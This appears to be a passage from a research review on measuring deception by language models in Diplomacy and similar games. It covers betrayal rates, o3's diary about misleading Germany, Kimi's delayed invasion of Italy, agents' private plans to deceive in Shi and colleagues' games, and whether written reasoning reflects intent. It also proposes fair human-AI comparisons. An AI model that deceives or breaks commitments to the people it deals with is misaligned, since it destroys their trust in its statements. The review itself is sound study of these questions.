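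Broken promises to stay away are harder to blame on incompetence, because a model normally has to order an attack, or help with one, to break them. Gemini broke 13% of its defence and neutrality promises combined, Mistral 26%, Qwen3 27% and Kimi 36% (calculated). These rates are better evidence of treachery than the overall rates, although some of the defence promises were offers of protection, which a model could break by doing nothing. They also differ more between models. Kimi's rate was nearly three times Gemini's, while the two broke almost the same share of their promises to attack or give support, at 63% and 62% (calculated).

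Language models have also broken promises in games outside Diplomacy where the moves are easy to get right. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six simple games in which each player announces an action and then privately chooses one. Across all combinations of announcements, the models departed from their announced action in about 56.6% of cases.

The 56.6% rate measures how often the models departed from their announcements, not how often they lied. Shi and colleagues counted every departure, including those that left everyone better off and those that helped the group at the model's own expense. Most of the models also broke promises without mentioning it in their reasoning, so they may not have registered the contradiction.

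### What GPT-4o counted as a promise

The first judge had instructions to count explicit commitments such as "I will", suggestions beginning "Let's" or "We should", and conditional offers. A study of cooperation can reasonably track all of these, but many are not commitments in the usual sense.

Suppose France, with an army in Burgundy, writes to Italy, "Let's take Munich. If you attack from Tyrolia, I'll support you." Italy answers that it would rather attack Vienna, so France leaves its army where it is, which betrays nobody. But the first judge would probably record a promise of support, and the second judge's instructions were to consider a failure to provide promised support as a possible violation. The second judge's prompt contained the promise and the actions that followed, but not Italy's reply. If the second judge saw Italy's orders, it might have worked out that the condition was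 not met, but it could also have recorded a betrayal.

Duffy and colleagues counted only the promise that the first judge was most confident about. This simplified the count, but the promises they included may not be typical. An explicit promise to support a particular move is probably easier to recognise than a vague promise of friendship, and the models broke promises of support most often.

The second judge also had to label the context of a betrayal as opportunistic, strategic, chaotic or the result of pressure, or leave the answer blank. It had no option to call the betrayal a mistake. Duffy and colleagues don't report how often it chose each answer. The software separately prompted each model to note which agreed moves it intended to make, but the betrayal rates don't use those notes.

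The method can also miss betrayals, because it checks only the next set of orders. In one game that Duffy and colleagues describe, Kimi, playing France, told Italy in the fall of 1906 to withdraw two armies. In return, it offered to send its army in Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps, and it presented the choice as one between peace and war. Italy did everything France asked. In the spring of 1908, France invaded Italy anyway, using the army in Tuscany.

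If France sent its army to Tuscany in 1906, as it had offered to, the judge would have had good reason to mark the promise as kept. The invasion came three turns too late to count, though most people would call it a betrayal.

### From promises to messages

A betrayal rate can be turned into a rate per message if you know how often the player makes promises:

broken promises per 100 messages = betrayal rate × promises per 100 messages

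If Kimi made 20 promises in every 100 messages and broke 51.2% of them, it would have broken about 10 promises per 100 messages.

Duffy and colleagues don't publish the number of promises per message, but their reliability test may offer a clue. Three judges agreed on 84% of 50 messages, with a kappa of 0.5, which implies they would have agreed on 68% by chance. You would expect that if each judge gave one answer to 80% of the messages and the other answer to 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the judges were deciding whether each message contained a promise, then either about a fifth or about four-fifths of the messages did. But Duffy and colleagues don't say exactly what the judges were deciding, and the sample is small.

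All the results in the next table are calculated, using both of those proportions and a lower one. The last column shows the reverse calculation for the people in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, who broke commitments in 1.5% of their messages to other humans.

| Promises per 100 messages (assumed) | Gemini: broken per 100 messages | Kimi: broken per 100 messages | Humans: share of promises broken |
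|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 15% |
| 20 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 7.5% |
| 80 | 28.2 | 41.0 | 1.9% |

If humans and chat models both made 10 promises per 100 messages, the models broke two to three times as large a share of their promises as humans did. If both made 80, the models broke about 19 to 27 times as large a share. The published results fit both cases, so we can't tell from them how much less reliable the models were.

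Even the smaller gap could be misleading, because the human figure comes from a detector that counts only particular moves in the orders. GPT-4o also counted vague suggestions and indirect violations, such as supporting somebody else's attack. It would probably have found more broken promises in the human games than the detector did, but Duffy and colleagues didn't score any human games.

The conversion is also uncertain because it isn't clear whether the judge recorded only its most confident choice of promise from each message or from each whole turn. If France sent four messages in each of the three rounds and the judge recorded one promise per turn, there would be one promise for every 12 messages. Gemini would then have broken 2.9 recorded promises per 100 messages and Kimi 4.3 (calculated). Those figures happen to resemble the 4 to 5% of messages that humans label as lies, but the resemblance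 is no more meaningful than the contrast between 5% and 51%.

### The deceiver and the pacifist

The best-known claims about lying chat models come from a different set of games and don't include a rate. In June 2025, Every (2025), a technology publication, reported on dozens of games, each played by seven chat models. Alex Duffy, who led the promise-tracking study, built the software. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the project's web page, lists 18 models and explains that each player could send up to five messages before giving orders.

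Every reported that in one of these games, OpenAI's o3 played Italy and told Germany that they were allies while secretly arranging Germany's downfall. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), a news report on Duffy's account of the games, adds that o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany. o3 also persuaded a Claude model, made by Anthropic, to change sides to seek a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won.

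The diary entry is stronger evidence of deception than a missing order, because it mentions an intention to mislead. But these are a few memorable episodes from many long games. The team hoped to see treachery, and wrote in its launch post on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page that finding out whether the models could lie and betray was "the cherry on top". Like Park and colleagues' examples from Cicero's games, the episodes show what o3 could do but not how often it did so.

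Another result makes o3 look less like a player who lies whenever lying helps it win. When Duffy and colleagues ran their benchmark without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi by 3.1 points on their scoring system. With negotiation, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relationships had made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, its agreements held it back, which wouldn't happen to a completely ruthless player. But o3 may have been as ruthless as Every described, and Kimi may have gained more from being able to talk.

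The Claude models got the opposite reputation, with Every writing that they had a "persistent preference for peace", even when it meant certain defeat. That is more about whom they attacked than whether they told the truth, since a player can keep every alliance and still lie about what another player said. But a player who rarely attacks has fewer chances to break a promise of peace, so the description would fit a low betrayal rate.

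Claude has behaved less peacefully in other games. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* describes simulated nuclear crises in which three leading models built up reputations and then exploited them. Claude was the best at this, though only in scenarios without a deadline. The rules and aims differed from Diplomacy's, so this doesn't refute Every's account, but it suggests that the peaceful behavior was not a fixed trait of Claude models.

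The betrayal rates also can't show whether o3 deserves its reputation as a master deceiver, or Claude its reputation as a pacifist. Duffy and colleagues tested o3 in their benchmark but tracked promises only for Gemini, Qwen3, Mistral and Kimi, so their study has no published betrayal rate for o3 or Claude.

### Claims about the 2026 models

In September 2026, people shared a chart that supposedly showed Claude models lying most in Diplomacy, and GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, winning without lying. This would almost exactly reverse the reputations from 2025. The claim circulated without a checkable method, so readers can't tell what counted as a lie, who identified the lies or what total the chart divided them by.

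Both rankings could be right, because they cover different models, but they could also be based on only a few games. Without knowing how the chart was made, we can't treat it as evidence that Claude models became less honest or that OpenAI's became more honest.

The newest models can deceive when a game requires it. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team has to avoid exposure. The models carried out joint schemes that required a lot of improvised bluffing. But evil players in that game have little choice but to deceive, so lying well there is a matter of skill. In Diplomacy, a player can also win by keeping promises until the last few turns.

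This makes it risky to apply the 2025 betrayal rates to current models. Stronger models may break fewer promises by mistake. In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, o3 made hardly any more invalid orders when it had more units to control, while most other models made more. Stronger models may also be better at planning and hiding betrayals. If mistakes became rarer and planned betrayals more common, the betrayal rate could stay the same while the reasons behind it changed.

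The opponents matter too. Duffy and colleagues describe another game in which Kimi, which had been aggressive towards Devstral Small, played Turkey against o3's Russia. Kimi could have defended itself, but it agreed to give up Constantinople for a ceasefire, and o3 later eliminated it. This is only one game, but it is a reason to doubt that Kimi would break half of its promises to human players or to models as strong as itself.

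### One judge for humans and models

One study, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), uses the same judge to compare the negotiation styles of humans and chat models, but it doesn't measure lying. Li, Ng and colleagues took 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games on the website webDiplomacy and had three small and medium-sized models write their own replies to a player's last message. The models saw the board, the conversation and the previous orders.

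A language model then marked whether the human and AI messages used each of eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and expressing personal thoughts. To stop longer messages from looking richer in tactics, Li and colleagues divided the marks by the number of sentences. They then averaged the results for each tactic and measured how far each model was from the humans:

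distance = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₈ − *h*₈)²]

Here *m* is the model's average for a tactic and *h* is the human average. A distance of zero would mean the model used all eight tactics as often as people did.

Magistral, the largest of the three models, came closest to the humans. A version of Llama trained to imitate a reasoning model was furthest from them. All three moved closer after Li and colleagues trained them on 18,420 messages from human players who were gaining supply centres.

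The eight tactics don't include lying. An apology counts as an apology whether or not the player is sorry, and an offer of support counts as discussing a move even if the player plans to attack. The models wrote only single replies and never submitted orders, so nobody could check whether they would have kept their promises. A model could match the human style perfectly and still be much more or less honest than human players.

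Li and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, which Duffy and colleagues don't report doing. Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages, and the judge agreed with them moderately well. However, human players wrote all of these messages, so the check doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate on messages written by models.

The study also suggests why counting promises might make models look worse. Li and colleagues noticed that people often hedged, went back over old agreements or admitted they were unsure, while the models tended to write as if everything were settled. A player who writes "I might be able to help with Munich" and then doesn't help has broken no clear promise, but a model that writes "I will support you into Munich" and doesn't has broken one, even if it was no more committed to the plan when it wrote the message.

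## Can an AI agent's own plans show whether it meant to deceive?

Counting broken promises can't show what a player was planning when it made them. Human players revealed their intent by marking their own lies, but none of the AI players in the Diplomacy studies did so. Evidence of an AI's intent would have to come from agreements in a formal language, a log of its planned moves, its private writing, or its answer when someone asks whether a message is a lie.

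### Formal agreements

Kramár and colleagues had their agents make promises through contracts rather than ordinary language, which removed any doubt about what a promise means. Two agents agree on a contract that limits the orders each may give on the next turn. If *R* contains every set of orders that the contract allows an agent, and *a* is the set it submits, the agent has broken the contract when *a* ∉ *R*.

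Under a peace contract, neither agent may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. A stricter contract specifies the order for every unit on both sides. Both contracts are unambiguous, unlike a message that just reads "Sure".

That makes a breach exact, but it doesn't reveal the intention behind it. Kramár and colleagues built three agents that break contracts, and all three negotiate in the same way as an agent that always keeps its word:

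- The Simple Deviator ignores its contracts when it picks its orders, so it keeps them only by coincidence.
- The Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract, compares its best orders with the best ones the contract allows, and breaks the contract if it expects to gain.
- The Learned Deviator keeps every contract until the gain from breaking one is large enough and the other agents are too weak to retaliate. After that it behaves like the Conditional Deviator.

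A breach by the Simple Deviator is closer to forgetting than to lying, while the Conditional Deviator exploits its partner's trust. The contracts and orders could look the same in both cases, and we can tell them apart only because the researchers wrote the programs.

Even reading the program doesn't settle whether the Conditional Deviator lied. It decides whether to break a contract only when it picks its orders, so when it agrees to one, it has no plan that contradicts its promise. The players Calhamer describes, who agree with everyone and choose later, are in much the same position.

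A low betrayal rate can be misleading, as it was for the Learned Deviator. Against six agents that punished broken contracts, it kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of the stricter ones. In the games where it broke a peace contract, it waited until turn 82 on average, out of about 101, and it won 53% of those games. It had been checking for a good moment to betray someone since the first turn, but a partner who saw only the 99.8% would think it very reliable.

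### Logs of planned moves

Cicero negotiates in ordinary language, but a log of its planned moves would show what it intended each time it sent a message. Park and colleagues claim that Cicero was already planning to attack when it made its promise to England about the North Sea, and the log could show whether they are right.

Cicero's planned moves would be strong evidence of whether it meant to deceive, because they guide both its messages and its final orders. A chat model has no separate planning engine, so its plan is just text it generates, like its messages.

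### Diaries and strategies

The software that Duffy and colleagues built prompts each model to write a private note on whether it intends to make the moves it has agreed to. This is the closest any of these Diplomacy studies comes to asking an AI to label its own messages as honest or deceptive.

But the model writes the note after sending its messages. If England promises to support Germany and then notes that it won't, it may have been lying when it made the promise or may have changed its mind since. The note would show that a message was a lie only if England repeated the promise after writing the note.

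Kimi invaded Italy after Italy had done everything Kimi asked. Duffy and colleagues describe this as calculated aggression, quoting a diary entry in which Kimi wrote that its army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy" and that moving it to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings. The attack was clearly deliberate, but the entry seems to date from the turn of the invasion, and the quoted part doesn't mention the earlier deal. To show that Kimi made its offer in bad faith, they would need an entry from 1906, when it made the offer.

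*SPIN-Bench* (2025), a set of planning and social reasoning tests that includes Diplomacy, uses a language model to judge whether each message fits the player's negotiation strategy. This could expose some insincere messages, but it could also miss the worst ones, because a friendly lie fits a strategy of feigning friendship.

Researchers can also tell a model to deceive. In one experiment, Duffy and colleagues told models playing Turkey to win over six hostile powers, and in some trials told them to do it by lying. There is little doubt about the purpose of the messages in those trials, but the experiment can't show how often a model would choose to lie without being told to.

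### A plan, an announcement and an action

The most direct test of intent comes from *When Agents Lie*, in which Shi and colleagues recorded what language models planned, announced and did. Each agent made one announcement to the whole group, then chose from a few possible actions. Unlike Diplomacy, the experiment had no map or private negotiation.

Five agents played each game for ten rounds. At the start of a round, each agent wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and finally chose their actions in private.

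In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gains $3. If one person switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises to $16, and that person gains $6.80 while the others gain $1.80 each. An agent therefore has a reason to announce "cheap" and order the expensive dish.

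Comparing the three records gives four possible outcomes. The shares below are averages across 18 combinations of model and game (three models, six games), in which all five agents were copies of the same model.

| Did the announcement match the plan? | Did the action match the announcement? | Outcome | Share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Honest throughout | 47% |
| No | No | Planned deception | 39% |
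| Yes | No | Unplanned deviation | 10% |
| No | Yes | Planned to deceive, then didn't | 4% |

About four in five broken announcements (calculated) were therefore planned deceptions. About one in ten plans to deceive (calculated) ended with the agent doing what it had announced, so comparing announcements with actions would miss those plans.

The results differ greatly between games, which the averages don't show. In the next table, the first figure is the share of announcements that the agents broke, and the figure in brackets is the calculated share of those breaches that were already in the private plan.

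| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (over 99%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (over 99%) |
| El Farol Bar (going out pays only if most stay home) | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons (overfishing ruins everyone) | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (someone must bear a cost) | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
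| Public Goods (each pays into a shared pool) | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already planned more than 90% of their deviations. In their summary, Shi and colleagues wrongly include GPT-5.2 in the El Farol Bar among these conditions, although the share there was only about a third. They also write that a single model ranged from perfect honesty to near-total deviation. No model covers that whole range in the ten-round averages, but Claude does in single rounds. It broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and none in Weakest Link, where a false announcement about effort can hurt the agent that makes it.

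Claude's deception rate in the Diner's Dilemma fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, once the agents had seen each other's choices. A study with only one round would have made Claude look completely dishonest.

A planned false announcement isn't always treacherous. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

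When Shi and colleagues had different models play together, some seemed to treat announcements as commitments and others as non-binding. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents gained an average of $0.02 per round in the Diner's Dilemma, while the Claude agents gained $2.62 each. This makes intent harder to judge, because an agent that expects nobody to believe its announcement may not be trying to mislead anyone. In Diplomacy, players know that promises aren't binding but still rely on some of them.

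### What these records would settle in Diplomacy

Suppose again that England promises to support a German attack on Sweden, and the support doesn't arrive. A plan from before the message would show whether the promise was a lie. To tell a change of mind from a mistake, we would also need a plan from just before England wrote its orders.

| Plan before the message | Plan before the orders | What happened |
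|---|---|---|
| Withhold support | Withhold support | England planned the deception in advance |
| Give support | Withhold support | England changed its mind later |
| Give support | Give support | England botched the order |

Shi and colleagues' method doesn't record a second plan, so it would count both of the last two rows as unplanned deviations. This hardly matters in their games, because an agent picks from at most six actions and is unlikely to choose the wrong one by accident. It could matter a lot in Diplomacy, where chat models often write invalid orders. The notes that Duffy and colleagues collected after negotiations could provide the second plan.

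The software would have to record the agent's plan before every message, because the plan can change during a turn. England might plan to help Germany, accept a better offer from Russia, and then assure Germany that nothing had changed. If the software had recorded only the first plan, this lie would look like an honest promise that England later broke.

### Does a written plan reflect what the model will do?

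Shi and colleagues call their measure *self-reported* premeditation because a private plan is text the model generates, and it may not reflect what produces the model's choices.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models hints to test questions, and the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines cases where a model's answer is fixed before it writes out its reasoning.

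*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether removing steps from models' written reasoning changed their answers. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In o4-mini, a model that OpenAI trained to reason, 74 to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. Written reasoning therefore can't be treated as equally reliable across models, or even across tasks for the same model.

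These results cast more doubt on a model's explanation of its motives than on its list of planned moves. To tell whether England lied, we need to know whether it planned to give the support, not whether it acted out of fear of Russia or greed for Norway. A reasoning step can also be accurate but unnecessary. A model that writes "I will withhold support" might have withheld it even without writing that down.

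Shi and colleagues' results give a rough check on whether plans predict actions. Agents broke their announcements about 90% of the time when they had planned to announce one thing and do another, compared with about 17% when the plan and announcement matched (both calculated). The plans clearly helped predict actions, although some of the difference comes from combining games with very different rates.

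In one case, GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, agents that planned to deceive broke their announcements only 7% of the time, compared with 35% for those that planned to be honest (both calculated). The agents saw everyone's announcements before acting, so many may have had good reason to change their minds. A plan can therefore be accurate when the model writes it but still be a poor predictor of what the agent does.

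### Does asking for a plan change behavior?

Asking for a plan could itself encourage deception. Shi and colleagues ask the agent what it will do and, separately, what it will announce, which may suggest that the two can differ. They also mention an earlier study by Poje and colleagues (2024), which found that letting models deliberate in private led to more strategic deception.

The software also shows the plan to the agent again before the announcement and before the final choice, so an agent may carry out a deception partly to stay consistent with what it wrote. That would raise the share of planned deviations. We can't tell how large either effect was without games in which the agents wrote no plan.

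Prompt wording also affects deception in other games. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had agents compete over resources and declare their next attacks. The agents deceived each other even without permission to lie. Explicit permission made deception more common, mostly through bluffs and diversions rather than direct backstabbing. A question such as "Is this message a lie?" reminds the model that lying is an option, though it doesn't give permission to lie.

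### Asking the model for a label

Asking an AI to label each message as truthful or deceptive before sending it, using the definition that Peskov and colleagues gave their players, would match the human evidence most closely. The labels could still be wrong, because the model might misunderstand the definition, misreport its plan, or have learned in training to avoid admitting that it lies. Under the broad definition in *WOLF*, even ordinary villagers labelled most of their statements as deceptive.

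With an AI, though, researchers can ask the question without affecting the game. They could copy the model's conversation just before it sends a message, ask the copy whether the message is a lie, and then discard the copy. The copy might answer incorrectly, but the original would never see the question, so asking couldn't make it more or less honest.

Researchers can also replay the same turn with an AI agent that has no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a human player. Duffy and colleagues replayed single turns between 30 and 120 times to test different instructions. The same method could show how often a model keeps a particular promise, and whether removing its written plan changes its orders.

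### The same standard for people

Most of these weaknesses also apply to the labels human players give their own messages. Players can mislabel a message, and having to label messages may change how they play, just as writing a plan may change what an AI does. Anyone who dismisses an AI's account of its intentions because of these problems would also have to dismiss the 5% lie rate for humans.

It would be equally unfair to believe an AI's private writing only when it suggests deception. People readily accept o3's diary entry about misleading Germany as a confession, but might dismiss an entry that claimed good faith. For both humans and AI, an admission is usually better evidence than a denial, because players have more reason to hide lies than to invent them. But circumstances can also encourage admissions. Peskov and colleagues offered a prize for successful lies, and Shi and colleagues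 told their agents to make strategic decisions that would maximise their outcome.

Planned moves may be the fairest evidence of intent to deceive, because both humans and AI agents can record them, as they did in the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran. The two records aren't equally reliable, since humans report their own plans while Cicero's come straight from its planning engine. Still, comparing the plans with the messages and final orders could show which broken promises each side had planned from the start of the round.

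## What would a fair comparison require?

A fair comparison would put humans and AI agents in the same games, give them equal reasons to lie, and judge all their messages the same way. No Diplomacy study has done all of this, but researchers have tried most of the methods needed.

### Guidance on human baselines

AI researchers often compare a model with a human baseline, meaning the results people get on the same test. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) gives three rules for a fair comparison. The test shouldn't accidentally favor one side, both sides should get the same or closely matched tasks, and researchers should run the human part as carefully as a psychology experiment, including a small trial run and participants from outside the research team.

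In Diplomacy, the first rule mostly concerns memory and fatigue. Unlike a program, a person gets tired during a three-hour game. But the chat models in Duffy and colleagues' games had to write their orders from their own summaries of the negotiations, while a person can usually scroll back through the messages. A fair test would give every player the full conversation and the same place to keep notes, and let the humans take breaks.

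*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what readers need to know about a human baseline, including how many people took part, how the researchers recruited and motivated them, how much time they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. It also recommends calculating the necessary sample size, following Wei and colleagues (2025), which it cites for fuller guidance.

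Published human baselines often omit details such as the time limit. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those gave a time limit. Time limits matter in Diplomacy too, because a rushed player may forget a promise.

This guidance is about measuring ability, where everyone is trying to get the right answer. Lying is a choice, so a fair comparison also requires human and AI players to have similar reasons to lie.

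### The same labels for both sides

Every player, human or AI, should label each message it sends using the same definition of a lie. Researchers can have a copy of an AI agent label the message, then discard the copy.

Players should also be able to mark messages that mislead without being false. In *Trilemma* (2026), 135 AI agents pursued the same task on behalf of people. Of these, 41 made false claims and another 66 misdirected the other side without making any specific false claim. A count of lies would miss those 66, and if AI agents use misdirection in place of lies more often than humans do, it would make them look more honest than they are.

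Experts should label a sample of messages twice, before and after seeing the orders. The first label would record what looked deceptive at the time, and comparing it with the second would show how much the experts rely on broken promises to identify deception. Two experts should label each message independently, so that readers can see how often the experts agree.

The experts also shouldn't know whether a human or an AI wrote each message, since someone who expects an AI to be treacherous may read its messages less charitably. Removing names isn't enough, because the writing style can reveal the AI. Software could rewrite all the messages in one plain style, with someone checking that the promises hadn't changed. The experts could also guess whether a human wrote each message. If they labelled similar messages differently depending on their guess, the labels would be biased.

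### Separate error rates for the detector

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured their detector's errors on human and Cicero messages combined, so a difference in error rates between the two could explain the gap they found. A false-positive rate of 0.4% for Cicero and about 1.2% for humans would be enough. Detecting a difference that large would take about 1,900 honest messages from each side, using the sample-size formula below.

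Measuring recall is harder because lies are rare. Experts should label every message the detector flags and a random sample of the rest, rather than labelling messages at random. The recall estimate would then weight each unflagged message in the sample by the number of unflagged messages it represents. Labelling only the flagged messages would show how many flags were wrong, but not how many lies the detector missed.

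### Lies per message, per commitment and per game

A fair study would report lies per message, per commitment and per game, along with the counts used to calculate them, because each rate favors a different kind of player.

Researchers need a rule for counting repeated commitments. If England promises Germany the same support in three messages on one turn, it has made one commitment. It has made two if it also assures Russia that it will stay out. For the rate per game, researchers can divide the number of lies by the number of turns on which the player still had units, since a player who is eliminated early has little time to lie.

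A player can also keep every promise because breaking them would never have helped. CTRL-D, the detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built to spot offers that are too good to be true, estimates how much a sender would gain by going back on a proposal. Researchers could use this estimate to compare AI and human players on promises that were equally tempting to break.

### Matching power, position and skill

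Some powers have more reason to lie than others. In the 24 games with Cicero, humans played France 14 times but England only five times. Duffy and colleagues tested their models only as France, and the models broke promises to their immediate neighbors more often than to other players. A model's betrayal rate as France may therefore not apply when it plays Turkey.

Playing the games in pairs would balance the powers between humans and AI agents. In the first game, humans could play England, Germany and Turkey while AI agents play the other four powers. In the second, they would swap, so each side would play all seven powers once per pair.

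Skill is harder to match. A player who is winning, as Cicero usually was, may have less need to lie, but winning could also make a player more treacherous. As the models in Duffy and colleagues' games gained supply centres, nearly all of them increasingly rated the other players as enemies. Researchers should therefore recruit people who win about as often as the AI does, or use a weaker version of the AI. They can also compare messages sent on the same turn by players with the same number of centres.

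Replays can put humans and AI agents in exactly the same position. Researchers could take a turn from a game between humans, put an AI agent in one player's seat, and compare its promises and moves with that player's. Meta's collection of 40,000 games has plenty of positions, but it lacks thorough labels for deception, so experts would have to label the human messages. Duffy and colleagues estimate that replaying one turn takes about an eightieth as much model input and output as playing a full game.

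However, a replay of one turn can't show a lie that benefits the liar two game years later. The AI agent would also inherit another player's friendships and grudges, and other programs would probably have to replace the original opponents.

### Hiding or balancing identity

People lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as they lied to each other, so the human lie rate depends partly on how many opponents people believe are AI.

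Hiding which players are AI only helps for a while. By the end of a game, even people who had never faced Cicero identified it with an average F-score of 0.77, and returning players did better. But Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded players' guesses on every turn, so researchers could compare the messages people sent to opponents they thought were human with those to opponents they thought were AI.

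A stronger test would randomly label each opponent "human" or "AI" beside their name. Players would have to agree beforehand to a game in which the labels might be wrong. If people lied more to opponents labelled "AI", whether or not the label was correct, the label would be the cause. The AI agents should see the same labels, since they might also treat humans and programs differently.

### The same goals, stakes and instructions

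Peskov and colleagues offered a prize for successful lies, and Duffy and colleagues told their models to expand aggressively. Either choice could change how often players lie or break promises, so human and AI players need the same goal. The simplest goal is a good final result, with no reward for lying.

Equal prizes may not matter equally to models and people, though. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 language models eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving sudoku puzzles. Offering the models money for correct answers didn't detectably change their performance, so researchers can't assume a $24 prize matters to a model as it does to a person. None of the tasks rewarded deception, however, so the result doesn't show whether money affects lying.

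Instructions about lying can also have unexpected effects. Agents in Bhandary and colleagues' resource game became more deceptive when they were given permission to lie, and lied less when they were given information about the state of their shared environment. In *Trilemma*, about 30 out of 100 agents made false claims whether or not they were told never to lie.

Human players and AI agents should get the same instructions, such as a sentence saying that the rules allow any statement, true or false. Researchers should then repeat some games with the instructions worded differently. If humans lie more than AI agents under one wording and less under another, neither result alone would show who is more honest.

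### Separating mistakes from betrayal

The game software should warn every player about an invalid order and let them fix it before the deadline, so that botched orders don't count as broken promises. Duffy and colleagues found that models wrote more successful orders when the prompt repeated the list of possible moves, explained support with 12 examples, and left out the history of past orders. Researchers should make such improvements before counting betrayals.

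A player can submit a valid order by mistake. Once the orders are locked, the software could show each player the promises they made and ask which ones they meant to keep. If England says it meant to support Germany but named the wrong fleet, that would count as a mistake. The answers should stay private and have no effect on the game, so players have little to gain from passing off a betrayal as a typing error. Asking before the orders are locked could remind players of promises they had forgotten and change the behavior being measured.

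### How many games it would take

Broken commitments are so rare that a small study can easily miss a real difference. In the games with Cicero, the detector flagged 0.76% of the messages that humans received from Cicero and 1.54% of those they received from other humans. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of messages they need from each side is:

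*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of success, which statisticians call power. With these rates, the calculation is:

7.84 × (0.00754 + 0.01516) / 0.0078² = about 2,900 messages

This treats messages as independent, like separate tosses of a coin, but one player may break several promises while another keeps every promise all game. To allow for this, researchers multiply *n* by the design effect:

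1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here, *m* is the number of messages per player, and ρ is the within-player correlation, which measures how much more alike one player's messages are than messages from different players. With 100 messages per player and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.99, so the study needs about twice as many messages as it would if they were all independent.

If the average rate is 1.54%, even a correlation of 0.01 means that individual players' rates have a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points (calculated). Some players would hardly ever break a promise, and others would do so several times as often as average. The real correlation could be higher, and a trial run could provide an estimate.

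The next table shows the calculated effect of different correlations, assuming 100 messages per player and the paired games described above.

| Within-player correlation | Messages per side | Players per side | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,900 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 5,800 | 59 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 17,400 | 175 | 50 |

These totals include messages to both humans and AI agents. Comparing only messages to humans would take about 28 games at a correlation of 0.01, if players wrote equally often to every opponent (calculated).

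The study needs more players most of all, because collecting more messages from the same people doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.01, raising the number of messages per player from 100 to 1,000 would reduce the number of players needed from 59 to 33, and no number of messages would bring it below 30 (calculated).

A fair comparison also needs more games, because players in the same game affect each other. One betrayal can set off several more, and one false offer of a draw can be a lie to every other player. The safest approach is to subtract the AI lying rate from the human lying rate in each pair of games and treat the difference as a single observation. The analysis also has to account for people who play more than once, because their habits would otherwise be counted several times.

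Fifty-nine copies of Cicero are still one program. Their games could show how Cicero compares with a group of people, but a claim about AI players in general would require data from many different models.

The correlation also affects how confident we can be in the existing results. The gap between 0.76% and 1.54% is 2.8 times its standard error if messages are independent, 2.4 times with a correlation of 0.01, and 1.6 times with a correlation of 0.05 (all calculated). The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so a correlation of 0.05 would make the difference inconclusive.

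### One measure for humans and models: the Mafia study

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, used the same measure for human and AI deceivers in Mafia (also called Werewolf). A secret team, the mafia, kills a player each night, and everyone votes to eliminate a suspect each day. Kao and colleagues ran 35 games in which copies of GPT-4o played every role and compared them with 28 human games from an earlier study. The AI games followed the same rules as the human ones, and the agents could choose when to speak instead of taking turns.

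A second model, GPT-4 Turbo, read each transcript without seeing the players' roles and named the two players it thought were mafia. It read each game up to the end of the first day, then up to the end of the second, and so on. The next table shows how often it correctly named at least one mafia member, with the number of transcripts in brackets.

| Transcript up to | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
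| Day 1 | 31.4% (35) | 46.4% (28) |
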